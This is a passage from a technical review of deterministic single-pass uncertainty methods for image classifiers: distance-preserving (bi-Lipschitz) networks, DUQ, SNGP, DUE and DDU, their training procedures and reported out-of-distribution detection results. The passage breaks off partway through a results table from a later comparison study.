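The third step also fails in some cases. Take two rows of four pixels, (1, 1, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 0, −0.5), and let H keep only the average, which is the lowest frequency. The difference between the rows is (1, 1, 1, −0.5). Its frequency components have magnitude 2.5 for the average and 1.5 for each of the other three, so the average dominates. A ReLU removes the one negative difference, which raises the difference between the averages from 0.625 to 0.75. If the branch is g(x) = −(5/6)·ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is below 1, the block's outputs are (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, −1) and (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Both average −0.125, so the low-frequency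 difference has vanished. The proof does not account for this cancellation because it uses only the magnitudes of the frequency components, not their signs. The case for low-frequency preservation therefore rests on measurements.

Smith and colleagues measured how often low frequencies dominated in trained Wide ResNets and how often the residual branch shrank low-frequency distances. For the input images, low frequencies dominated in 66% of the cases tested on CIFAR-10, 80% on MNIST and 86% on Fashion-MNIST. Inside the networks, the figure sometimes fell below 20%. Yet when the coefficient was below 1, the branch shrank the low-frequency distance in every case on all three datasets.

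Spectral normalization made a clear difference on MNIST, where the first block met the low-frequency preservation condition in only 60% of cases without it. On CIFAR-10, the network met the condition in every case at every setting, even without any normalization. Low-frequency preservation therefore cannot explain a benefit of spectral normalization on CIFAR-10.

The group's detection results point the same way. These are AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 other classes:

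| Coefficient | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.935 | 0.869 | 94.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.933 | 0.873 | 94.9% |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.897 | 95.8% |
| 6 | 0.930 | 0.892 | 95.5% |
| No normalization | 0.956 | 0.902 | 95.5% |

The unconstrained network had the highest average on both tests. The differences on house numbers are about as large as the reported uncertainty, but the strict settings are clearly worse on CIFAR-100. Smith and colleagues included these figures only to show that they had trained the networks properly.

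They also searched for collapsed pairs directly. Their algorithm starts from an image and takes small random steps, each adjusted so that the distance from the original features barely changes. On CIFAR-10, it moved images by 4.47 units while the features moved by 0.67 without normalization and by 0.89 with a coefficient of 0.9. This suggests that the constraint makes collapse somewhat harder, although these distances also depend on the scale of each network's features. Contrary to the theory, low-frequency changes were easier to hide than high-frequency ones. With the coefficient at 0.9, low-frequency changes moved the features by 0.63 and high-frequency changes moved them by 0.90. The search stopped finding hidden low-frequency changes only when the group inserted a low-pass filter after every block, and the filters greatly reduced accuracy.

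A Wide ResNet loses still more information at the end, where it averages each channel of the final 8-by-8 map into a single number. This keeps only the zero-frequency component of each channel.

### Networks that satisfy both bounds exactly

Some networks satisfy both bounds by construction. All three designs below keep the number of dimensions constant, so the dimension argument does not apply to them.

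**Invertible residual networks.** Behrmann and colleagues build the whole network from residual blocks that satisfy the theorem. Where an ordinary network would discard pixels, theirs rearranges them into additional channels. We can recover a block's input x from its output y by starting with x₀ = y and repeating

xₖ₊₁ = y − g(xₖ).

Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the Lipschitz constant of g, so a smaller constant means faster recovery. For CIFAR-10 images, 5 to 20 rounds left no visible error.

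The constraint reduced accuracy slightly at c = 0.9 and more at c = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a network with 54 blocks had an error rate of 6.7% without normalization, 6.8% with c = 0.9 and 8.7% with c = 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding error rates were 24.0%, 24.6% and 29.5%. Training took 0.5 seconds per batch instead of 0.2. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that reversible networks also need considerably more memory, which is partly why they rejected them for DUE.

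However, the guaranteed bounds are very loose. Each branch contains three convolutions, so its constant is at most c³. With c = 0.9, the lower bound for all 54 blocks is (1 − 0.729)⁵⁴, or about 10⁻³¹. With c = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.0007 and the upper bound is about 580. Behrmann and colleagues evaluated classification and image generation, not uncertainty. They also found that an ordinary residual network trained on MNIST was invertible without any constraint, while one trained on CIFAR-10 was not.

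Lipschitz bounds from spectral normalization are loose partly because they multiply the norms of successive weight matrices. For example, diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1) both have norm 1, so the bound for their product is 1. But their product is diag(0.1, 0.1), which has norm 0.1, because each matrix shrinks the direction that the other preserves. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) introduces BiLipNet, which avoids much of this slack by bounding all the weights in a residual layer together.

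Their layers F are strongly monotone, which means that for any two inputs

⟨F(x) − F(x′), x − x′⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x′‖².

If the input to a monotone layer moves some distance in one direction, the output moves at least μ times as far in that direction, so the layer has a lower Lipschitz bound of μ. Wang and colleagues derived a matrix inequality that guarantees both μ and an upper bound ν. They wrote the weights as functions of free parameters so that every choice of parameters satisfies the inequality, which allows the network to be trained with ordinary gradient descent. They place orthogonal layers between the monotone ones to rotate or reflect the features without changing any distance.

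To test the design, Wang and colleagues replaced the three groups of residual layers in SNGP with their own and gave both versions the same certified bounds. They removed batch normalization from SNGP so that its bounds would hold. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on clean test images:

| Data | c | SNGP accuracy | BiLipNet accuracy | SNGP ECE | BiLipNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
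| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 72.5% | 86.7% | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 62.7% | 84.5% | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 36.9% | 51.0% | 0.131 | 0.230 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 33.0% | 55.2% | 0.117 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 26.5% | 54.4% | 0.101 | 0.194 |

BiLipNet was much more accurate than SNGP at every setting. It was also better calibrated on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its calibration error was nearly twice as large as SNGP's. Both models were far less accurate than SNGP in its usual form, which scored 96.0% on CIFAR-10 in van Amersfoort and colleagues' comparison. The invertible residual network with c = 0.5 reached 91.3%, though with a different architecture.

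With c = 0.35, the upper bound of each group is 18.6 times its lower bound. Even if everything between the groups preserved distances perfectly, the ratio across all three groups could reach about 6,400. These image tests measured accuracy and calibration, while the test of OOD separation used the two-moons data. In that test, with c = 0.1, Wang and colleagues' network completely separated the OOD cluster from the training data, but SNGP did not. Their network needs about 1.5 times as many parameters as SNGP.

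**Direct control of the whole network.** The method in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* sets both bounds with two parameters, α and β, however many layers the network has. It starts from a convex neural network G(y), whose output is a single number and whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Adding ‖y‖²/(2β) gives a function F that curves upwards by at least 1/β in every direction. For an input x, the network's output is

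f(x) = argmax over y of {⟨y, x⟩ − F(y)} + αx.

The more steeply F curves, the less the maximising y moves when x changes. F curves by at least 1/β, so y moves at most β times as far as x. Adding αx to y gives an output that moves at least α times and at most α + β times as far as x. In one dimension with G = 0, for example, the maximum is at y = βx and the output is (α + β)x. If G curves very steeply, y hardly moves and the output is close to αx.

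These bounds are much tighter than those of spectral normalization. A spectrally normalized network could fit y = 50x only when its permitted Lipschitz constant was about 100, while the new network needed only 50, the function's actual Lipschitz constant. The paper also reports better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods.

The main drawback is that every prediction requires solving an optimization problem. In practice, the solver stops after a finite number of steps, and for that case the paper proves only the upper bound. Its evidence for the lower bound, which prevents collapse, is experimental. A single network of this type is also limited to gradients of convex functions, so it cannot represent even a rotation by 90 degrees.

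### Why avoiding collapse is not enough

An invertible network never gives two inputs the same features, so it might seem an ideal basis for an OOD detector. A common way to build one is to train the network F to map familiar images to a simple distribution, such as a standard normal one. The density that the model assigns to an image x is then given by

log p(x) = log p_z(F(x)) + log |det J_F(x)|,

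where p_z is the simple density and the last term measures how much F expands or contracts volume around x. An unfamiliar image should have a low density. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep generative models know what they don't know?*, found that an invertible model trained on CIFAR-10 gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than its own training images.

Even a perfect model of the familiar inputs can assign higher density to unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar inputs have 3,072 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The unfamiliar inputs lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so their log-density under the model is higher by 1,152 on average. Images of house numbers similarly have pixel values that vary less than those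 of photographs.

One response is to test whether the density is typical rather than whether it is high. In the example, familiar inputs have a squared length of about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78, while unfamiliar ones have a squared length of about 768. A test that flags unusually high densities as well as low ones separates them easily, but it fails when unfamiliar inputs happen to have typical densities.

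*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises the more basic objection that density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks more unusual. If we record y = x⁴ instead, the same two points have densities of 50 and 0.62, and 0.9 looks more unusual. No information has changed, because we can recover x from y.

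A bi-Lipschitz constraint limits this effect only weakly. Under Behrmann and colleagues' bounds, the volume term for ten blocks with constants of 0.1 can still differ between two CIFAR-10 images by about 6,200 nats, or 2.9 bits per pixel value. Their invertible model used 3.45 bits per value to encode CIFAR-10 images, so the permitted variation is nearly as large as the whole score.

The objection about coordinates does not apply to a ratio of two densities. Changing from x to y divides the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs by the same factor, 4x³, so their ratio stays the same. Meinke and Hein's method uses such a ratio, but it requires a model of what unfamiliar inputs look like.

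Distances, like densities, depend on the choice of coordinates, so SNGP and DUE do not avoid that dependence by measuring distances between features learned from labels instead of estimating the density of images. For example, the points 0.1 and 0.2 are as far apart as 0.8 and 0.9 when we measure x, but the second pair is about 160 times as far apart when we measure x⁴. Even perfectly preserved distances would not solve the problem of low-variance inputs. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, two familiar inputs are typically 78 apart, while an unfamiliar input is only about 62 from a familiar one. A Gaussian process applied directly to those inputs, with no feature extractor that could collapse distances, would be more certain about the unfamiliar inputs than about new inputs of the familiar kind.

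## Four methods and the results their developers reported

Ordinary image classifiers do not meet the conditions of the residual-block theorem, but researchers can still train networks to preserve distances approximately and measure whether this helps. Four methods from 2020 and 2021 take this approach. All estimate uncertainty in a single forward pass, but they differ in how they constrain the feature extractor and how they compute uncertainty from its features.

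| Method | Constraint on the feature extractor | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) | Gradient penalty | Distance to the nearest class centroid |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process approximated with random features |
| DUE | Spectral normalization, including batch normalization | Gaussian process approximated with inducing points |
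| DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) | Spectral normalization | Density of a Gaussian mixture fitted after training |

### DUQ

In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues revived radial basis function networks, which researchers had largely abandoned because they were hard to train. DUQ has no softmax layer. Instead, each class c has a learned matrix W_c, which turns the features h(x) into a vector with n entries, and a centroid e_c, which marks the usual position of that class's training examples. The score for class c is

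K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

The length scale σ determines how quickly the score falls with distance. If σ = 0.1 and each entry differs from the centroid's matching entry by 0.1, the score is 0.61. It drops to 0.14 for a difference of 0.2 and to 0.01 for 0.3. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and its uncertainty is 1 minus that score, written 1 − max K_c in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). The scores don't have to add up to 1, so an input that fits no class can have a low score for all of them.

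Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the scores for a batch of examples and the loss −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)], where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This pulls each example towards its own centroid and away from the rest.
2. Add the gradient penalty λ·(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².
3. Update the extractor and the matrices W_c by gradient descent, with an extra penalty on large weights. Without that extra penalty, the centroids keep drifting outwards.
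4. Update the centroids with running averages. For each class, keep a count N_c and a vector sum m_c. Multiply both by γ, then add (1 − γ) times the batch's number of examples of that class to N_c and (1 − γ) times the sum of their vectors W_c h(x) to m_c. The new centroid is m_c/N_c. A γ between 0.99 and 0.999 keeps the centroids stable.

The gradient in step 2 measures how fast the total score changes as the pixels change. The penalty is two-sided because it applies to gradients shorter than 1 as well as longer ones. Training with it requires differentiating the total score with respect to the pixels, then differentiating the result with respect to the weights, which slows training considerably. One pass through the training data took 21 seconds for an ordinary network, 27 for DUQ without the penalty, 103 for DUQ with it, and 105 for an ensemble of five. DUQ therefore takes about as long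 to train as the ensemble, but at prediction time it is about four times as fast as the ensemble and 25% slower than an ordinary network.

The penalty acts along only one direction at each input, and it also conflicts with the loss, which pulls training examples onto their centroids. An example exactly on its centroid has the maximum score, so the gradient is close to zero and the penalty is close to λ. The penalty therefore pushes examples off the centroid. This conflict may be one reason accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% without the penalty to 93.2% with λ = 0.5.

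Van Amersfoort and colleagues first trained a three-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and used handwritten digits as OOD data. DUQ had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary network and 0.861 for an ensemble of five. Nearly all of this gain came from the distance-based output layer, since DUQ scored 0.948 without the penalty and only 0.932 with λ = 0.5. A method based on generative models scored higher than DUQ, at 0.994.

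The penalty mattered more on CIFAR-10, where the group used an 18-layer residual network and pictures of house numbers as OOD data:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.1% | 0.906 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 94.2% | 0.861 |
| DUQ with λ = 0.5 | 93.2% | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five | 95.2% | 0.933 |

Without the penalty, DUQ was worse than an ordinary network. Its developers suspected that photographs of the same class vary more than images of the same type of clothing, so training has more variation to collapse. They chose the penalty weight λ for CIFAR-10 without OOD images, by checking how well the uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out training data.

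DUQ is hard to train with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and uses spectral normalization instead. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* keeps DUQ's output layer but replaces the penalty with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction.

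### SNGP

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* recommends setting the bound c in SNGP's spectral normalization by trying 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and choosing the smallest value that does not reduce accuracy. For a 28-layer Wide ResNet, this led to c = 6, far above the range in which the theorem guarantees a lower bound.

To avoid the cost of an exact Gaussian process, SNGP uses D random features, usually 1,024:

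Φ(h) = √(2/D)·cos(Wh + b).

The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. The software draws them once and never changes them. To see why this works, consider one row w of W and two feature vectors h and h′. The product of their cosines satisfies

2·cos(w·h + b)·cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b).

The last term averages to zero over b, and the remaining term averages over w to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), the radial basis function kernel. The dot product Φ(h)ᵀΦ(h′) therefore approximates the kernel. With 1,024 random features, the estimate for two distant inputs fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

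The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the logit of each class k as Φ(h(x))ᵀβ_k, and train the weights β_k together with the extractor, using the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. Apply spectral normalization to the extractor after every update.
3. During the last pass through the data, build a D × D precision matrix for each class: P_k = τI + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ. Here pᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k for training example i. The sum can grow batch by batch, so the software never needs all the data in memory.
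4. Invert each matrix once.
5. For a new input, compute the variance of each logit as ΦᵀP_k⁻¹Φ and use it to reduce the model's confidence.

Step 3 is a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights β_k as the centre of a normal distribution whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves around them. The factor p(1 − p) comes from this curvature. It is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so training examples that the model classifies confidently do little to reduce the variance.

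In 2020, the group averaged the softmax probabilities over ten random draws of the logits. The draws are cheap because they do not require running the network again. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that a simple formula works about equally well:

p = softmax(logits / √(1 + (π/8)·variance)).

The division shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so it leaves the predicted class unchanged. Suppose there are two classes and their logits differ by 4, which gives the predicted class a probability of 0.982. If τ = 1, the variance cannot go much above 1, and the probability falls only to 0.967. If τ = 0.001, the value in the 2020 experiments, the variance can approach 1,000, and the probability falls to 0.55. Calibration therefore depends heavily on the scale of the variance, which Liu and colleagues set using a small held-out set of familiar data.

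In 2020, the group applied layer normalization to the features before the Gaussian process, a step that works against the aim of preserving distance. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a feature vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become identical. It can therefore erase a distance between two inputs that the extractor had preserved. The group found that performance was not sensitive to these settings.

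The 2020 and 2022 papers both tested each component separately. The table shows Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. OOD detection is measured by AUPR in 2020 and by AUROC in 2022, and ECE is for clean test images:

| Version | House numbers, 2020 | CIFAR-100, 2020 | ECE, 2020 | House numbers, 2022 | CIFAR-100, 2022 | ECE, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.023 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.028 |
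| Normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.025 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.027 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.029 | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.017 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.018 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.017 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.010 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.011 |

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of OOD images in the test, which is about 0.72 here because there are about 26,000 test images of house numbers and 10,000 from CIFAR-10. The ordinary network's 0.781 is only slightly better. The choice of uncertainty score may explain part of this poor result. The group used a score that depends on the size of the logits, because it worked better for distance-aware models, and applied it to the ordinary network too.

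The two papers support different conclusions about spectral normalization. In the 2020 paper, spectral normalization and the Gaussian process each improved OOD detection, and combining them worked best. On CIFAR-100, neither helped much alone, but together they raised the AUPR for house numbers from 0.882 to 0.923. In the 2022 paper, the Gaussian process accounted for nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10, and normalization alone had no measurable effect. On CIFAR-100, SNGP had an AUROC of 0.846 for house numbers and the Gaussian process alone had 0.835, a difference smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs. The group changed the metric, the uncertainty score and the way of computing probabilities between the papers, so it is unclear which change removed the benefit of normalization.

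SNGP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary network's in both papers. In the 2020 paper, an SNGP prediction took 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary network and 38.1 for the ensemble of ten.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet and measured its accuracy and calibration. SNGP lowered the calibration error from 0.032 to 0.013 on clean images and from 0.103 to 0.045 on corrupted ones, with almost no change in accuracy. The Gaussian process alone lowered it to 0.017 and 0.049, while normalization alone raised the error on clean images to 0.079. These results again suggest that most of the improvement came from the output layer.

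Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, improved OOD detection more than normalization did. With an augmentation method called AugMix, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.978 for the Gaussian process without normalization and 0.976 for full SNGP. Liu and colleagues argue that augmentation also makes a network distance-aware, because it teaches the network which changes to an image are unimportant. Unlike spectral normalization, augmentation requires a designer to know those changes in advance.

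They also tested on bacterial DNA, for which there was no established augmentation method. They trained on ten groups of bacteria and used sixty groups discovered later as OOD data, since a laboratory would also encounter new groups over time. The AUROC rose from 0.640 for an ordinary network to 0.658 with normalization, 0.654 with the Gaussian process and 0.672 with both. An ensemble reached 0.671. Both components helped on this test, but even the best single model was only moderately better than chance.

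### DUE

Van Amersfoort and colleagues designed DUE in 2021 partly to avoid a flaw in SNGP's random features. SNGP's output layer has a fixed number of weights, and every training example adds to their precision. With enough data, the variance becomes small even in regions that contain no data. They showed this on a one-dimensional regression problem with no training data between −3 and 3. SNGP's uncertainty in that gap was very high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as low there as near the data.

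DUE instead uses inducing points, a small set of m artificial points in feature space that stand in for the training data. For each class, the model learns a normal distribution, with mean vector a and covariance matrix S, over the logit's values at these points. Let k be the vector of kernel values between a new input's features and the inducing points, K the matrix of kernel values between the inducing points, and μ a learned constant. If the kernel of a point with itself is 1, the logit has

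mean = μ + kᵀK⁻¹(a − μ) and variance = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k + kᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k.

Far from all inducing points, k approaches zero and the variance approaches 1. With a single inducing point and S = 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at that point and 0.98 at a distance of 2. More training data can reduce S but cannot remove the uncertainty far from the inducing points.

To train DUE:

1. Run 1,000 random training examples through the extractor. Group their features into m clusters with the k-means algorithm and use the cluster centres as the first inducing points. Set the kernel's length scale to the average distance between the features.
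2. For each batch, apply spectral normalization to the convolutions and to batch normalization, and compute the features and the distribution of the logits.
3. Maximise the expected log-probability of the correct labels, minus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for moving the learned distribution away from the Gaussian process's prior. Update the extractor, inducing points, a, S and kernel settings together.
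4. To make a prediction, draw 32 sets of logits, apply softmax to each and average the probabilities. The entropy of the average is the uncertainty.

Ten inducing points were enough for DUE on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 95.6% with ten points and 95.5% with 1,000, a difference within the noise. DUE's uncertainty on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on distances to ten learned points, much as DUQ's depends on distances to ten centroids.

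In the group's main comparison, all methods used the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.2% | 0.932 | 1× |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 | 3.5× |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 1× |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | 1× |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.967 | 5× |

DUE closed most of the gap between the ordinary network and the ensemble but lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. One pass through the data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the ordinary network. DUE's calibration error was 0.018, the same as the SNGP paper reported for SNGP in 2020.

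DUE can also predict quantities, which DUQ's class-by-class loss does not allow. The group tested it on about 750 records from the Infant Health and Development Program, where the task was to predict how much an individual would benefit from a treatment and refer the most uncertain cases to an expert. With the most uncertain 10% of cases referred, DUE's root-mean-square error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.76 for an ensemble of five networks. When the 10% were chosen at random, the errors were 0.91 and 1.14. DUE was therefore more accurate even with random referral, and referring by uncertainty reduced its error by a larger proportion. In a harder version with shifted data and half of the cases referred, the errors were 1.05 for DUE and 1.19 for the ensemble. DUE's network in these tests had a normalization coefficient of 0.95 and no downsampling, so it was closer to the theorem's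 conditions than the image classifiers were.

### DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP were necessary at all. DDU trains an ordinary softmax classifier with skip connections and spectral normalization, and measures the density of its features only after training has finished:

1. Run the training set through the finished network once. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the features, and the share π_c of examples in that class.
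2. For a new input with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c·N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the density of a normal distribution. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty.
3. If the density is high enough to trust the prediction, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty.

An implementation should work with log densities, because densities in hundreds of dimensions are too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. It may also have to stabilise the covariance matrices. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while a Wide ResNet produces 640 features, so each class's covariance matrix has no inverse unless the programmer adjusts it, for example by adding a small constant to the diagonal. The matrices can also take up a lot of memory. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, they contain about 4.2 billion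 numbers. Liu and colleagues considered such mixtures too computationally demanding for ImageNet, although Mukhoti and colleagues did report ImageNet results.

DDU measures aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately because a single score can confuse them. Suppose an ambiguous digit lies halfway between two of DUQ's centroids and differs from each by 0.2 in every entry. With σ = 0.1, the digit's highest score is 0.14. A picture of a shoe at the same distance from its nearest centroid also scores 0.14, so the score can't distinguish the familiar but ambiguous digit from the unfamiliar shoe.

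Softmax entropy has a related problem, which Mukhoti and colleagues derived from a standard identity for ensembles. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction equals the average entropy of its members plus a term for their disagreement, which measures epistemic uncertainty. If two inputs have the same total but the members disagree more about one of them, their average entropy must be lower for that input. At least one member is therefore more confident about the input with more epistemic uncertainty, and someone who trains only one network cannot know whether it is such a member.

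DDU uses a Gaussian mixture to estimate the density of the features and a separate softmax layer to predict the labels, because the mixture that best describes the density is generally not the one that best predicts the labels. In an artificial example with three classes and 4% of labels wrong, a fitted mixture assigned no uncertainty to a point whose label was ambiguous. Temperature scaling can also improve the softmax probabilities without changing the density.

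Mukhoti and colleagues tested the separation with active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses the examples for an expert to label next. The models chose from 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while an ordinary network that chose by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%, because ambiguous digits have high entropy but teach the model little. With only clean digits, DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy and the ordinary network needed 245. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 when it chose by disagreement, but took three times as long to train.

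The OOD tests used Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. The group applied temperature scaling before measuring calibration:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.009 | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.016 | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.018 | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
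| DDU | 96.0% | 0.009 | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.008 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

The ensemble's scores here use the entropy of its averaged prediction. DDU matched the ensemble on house numbers and was better on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, DDU had an AUROC of 0.831 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.830 for the ensemble and 0.789 for SNGP.

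The hardest test used ImageNet-O, photographs selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers. With a 50-layer Wide ResNet, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.504, DDU 0.632 and an ensemble of three 0.580. With VGG-16, a network without skip connections or spectral normalization, the same density method had an AUROC of 0.517. Mukhoti and colleagues see this as evidence for the bi-Lipschitz constraint, but the networks also differ in architecture. They acknowledge that skip connections may explain part of the benefit even without normalization.

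Spectral normalization can also be used with scores that do not measure distance. In 2024, researchers combined it with the energy score, which is computed from the size of the logits, to detect OOD inputs among images that can have several correct labels.

### Comparing the reported results

All four methods have results for the same task: training on CIFAR-10 and detecting pictures of house numbers. The table collects the AUROCs from four papers:

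| Method | van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2020 | van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021 | Mukhoti and colleagues, 2021 | Liu and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.947 |
| DUQ | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.937 | – |
| SNGP | – | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| DUE | – | 0.958 | – | – |
| DDU | – | – | 0.979 | – |

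In every column, the best single-pass method is the one that the paper's authors developed. The ordinary network's score varies from 0.906 to 0.946 across the columns, a difference as large as most of the improvements. Some of this comes from the smaller network in the first column. DUQ beat the ordinary network by 0.021 in its original paper and by 0.008 in the DUE paper, but lost to it by 0.007 in the DDU paper. Van Amersfoort is an author of all three, so unfamiliarity with DUQ probably doesn't explain the decline. Similarly, SNGP beat the ordinary network by 0.014 in its developers' 2022 tests, but by only 0.008 in one of the other two papers, and it lost by 0.004 in the other.

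The developers mostly avoided tuning their settings on the OOD test images. For example, they chose the normalization coefficient by its effect on accuracy. But they also chose the architectures, uncertainty scores and OOD datasets, and each of these choices can change how the methods rank. In 2022, Liu and colleagues' SNGP scored 0.960 on house numbers with the highest softmax probability as its confidence score, and 0.984 with the score from the 2020 paper. This difference is larger than SNGP's lead over the ordinary network.

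Most of the image tests also used pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels and OOD sets from entirely different collections. Results were much weaker on harder OOD data, where the best single-model AUROC was 0.67 for newly discovered bacteria and 0.63 for ImageNet-O. An AUROC of 0.98 on house numbers is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would detect the unfamiliar inputs a deployed system meets.

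DUQ and DDU remain in use as reference methods. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both and runs DUQ with a length scale of 0.1, 512-dimensional centroids, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.5. Tests of OOD detectors now use larger images and newer networks, such as the vision transformer in Shin and Kim's 2026 comparison. The image classifiers in the main experiments on these four methods were all convolutional.

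## Comparisons by other groups and designs that drop the constraint

The original tests of the four methods mostly measured whether a model could spot images from a different dataset. A deployed model also has to recognise its own mistakes when conditions change gradually, for example as a street gets darker towards evening. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) reimplements six single-pass methods and tests both abilities. It concludes that the methods detect OOD inputs well, but that most are no better than an ordinary softmax layer at recognising their own mistakes.

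### Six methods under gradual change

Postels and colleagues group single-pass methods by what keeps unfamiliar inputs from collapsing (the columns below) and by how they compute uncertainty (the rows):

| | Preserving distance | Preserving information |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centroids | DUQ | – |
| Gaussian process | SNGP, DUE | – |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | DDU | MIR, DCU |
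| Density from an invertible network | – | PostNet, invertible classifiers |

They left out DUE because it is similar to SNGP, and invertible classifiers because they restrict the architecture and are often unstable in training. The remaining six methods used the same residual network but differed in their output layers and training objectives. For comparison, they also included softmax entropy, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with different units switched off at random and measures how much the predictions vary.

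The classification tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. The other two tests used semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. One applied the same corruptions to Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. For the other, the group trained the models on midday scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, then lowered the sun from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps.

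The table shows the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. This is an AUROC for errors rather than for OOD inputs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
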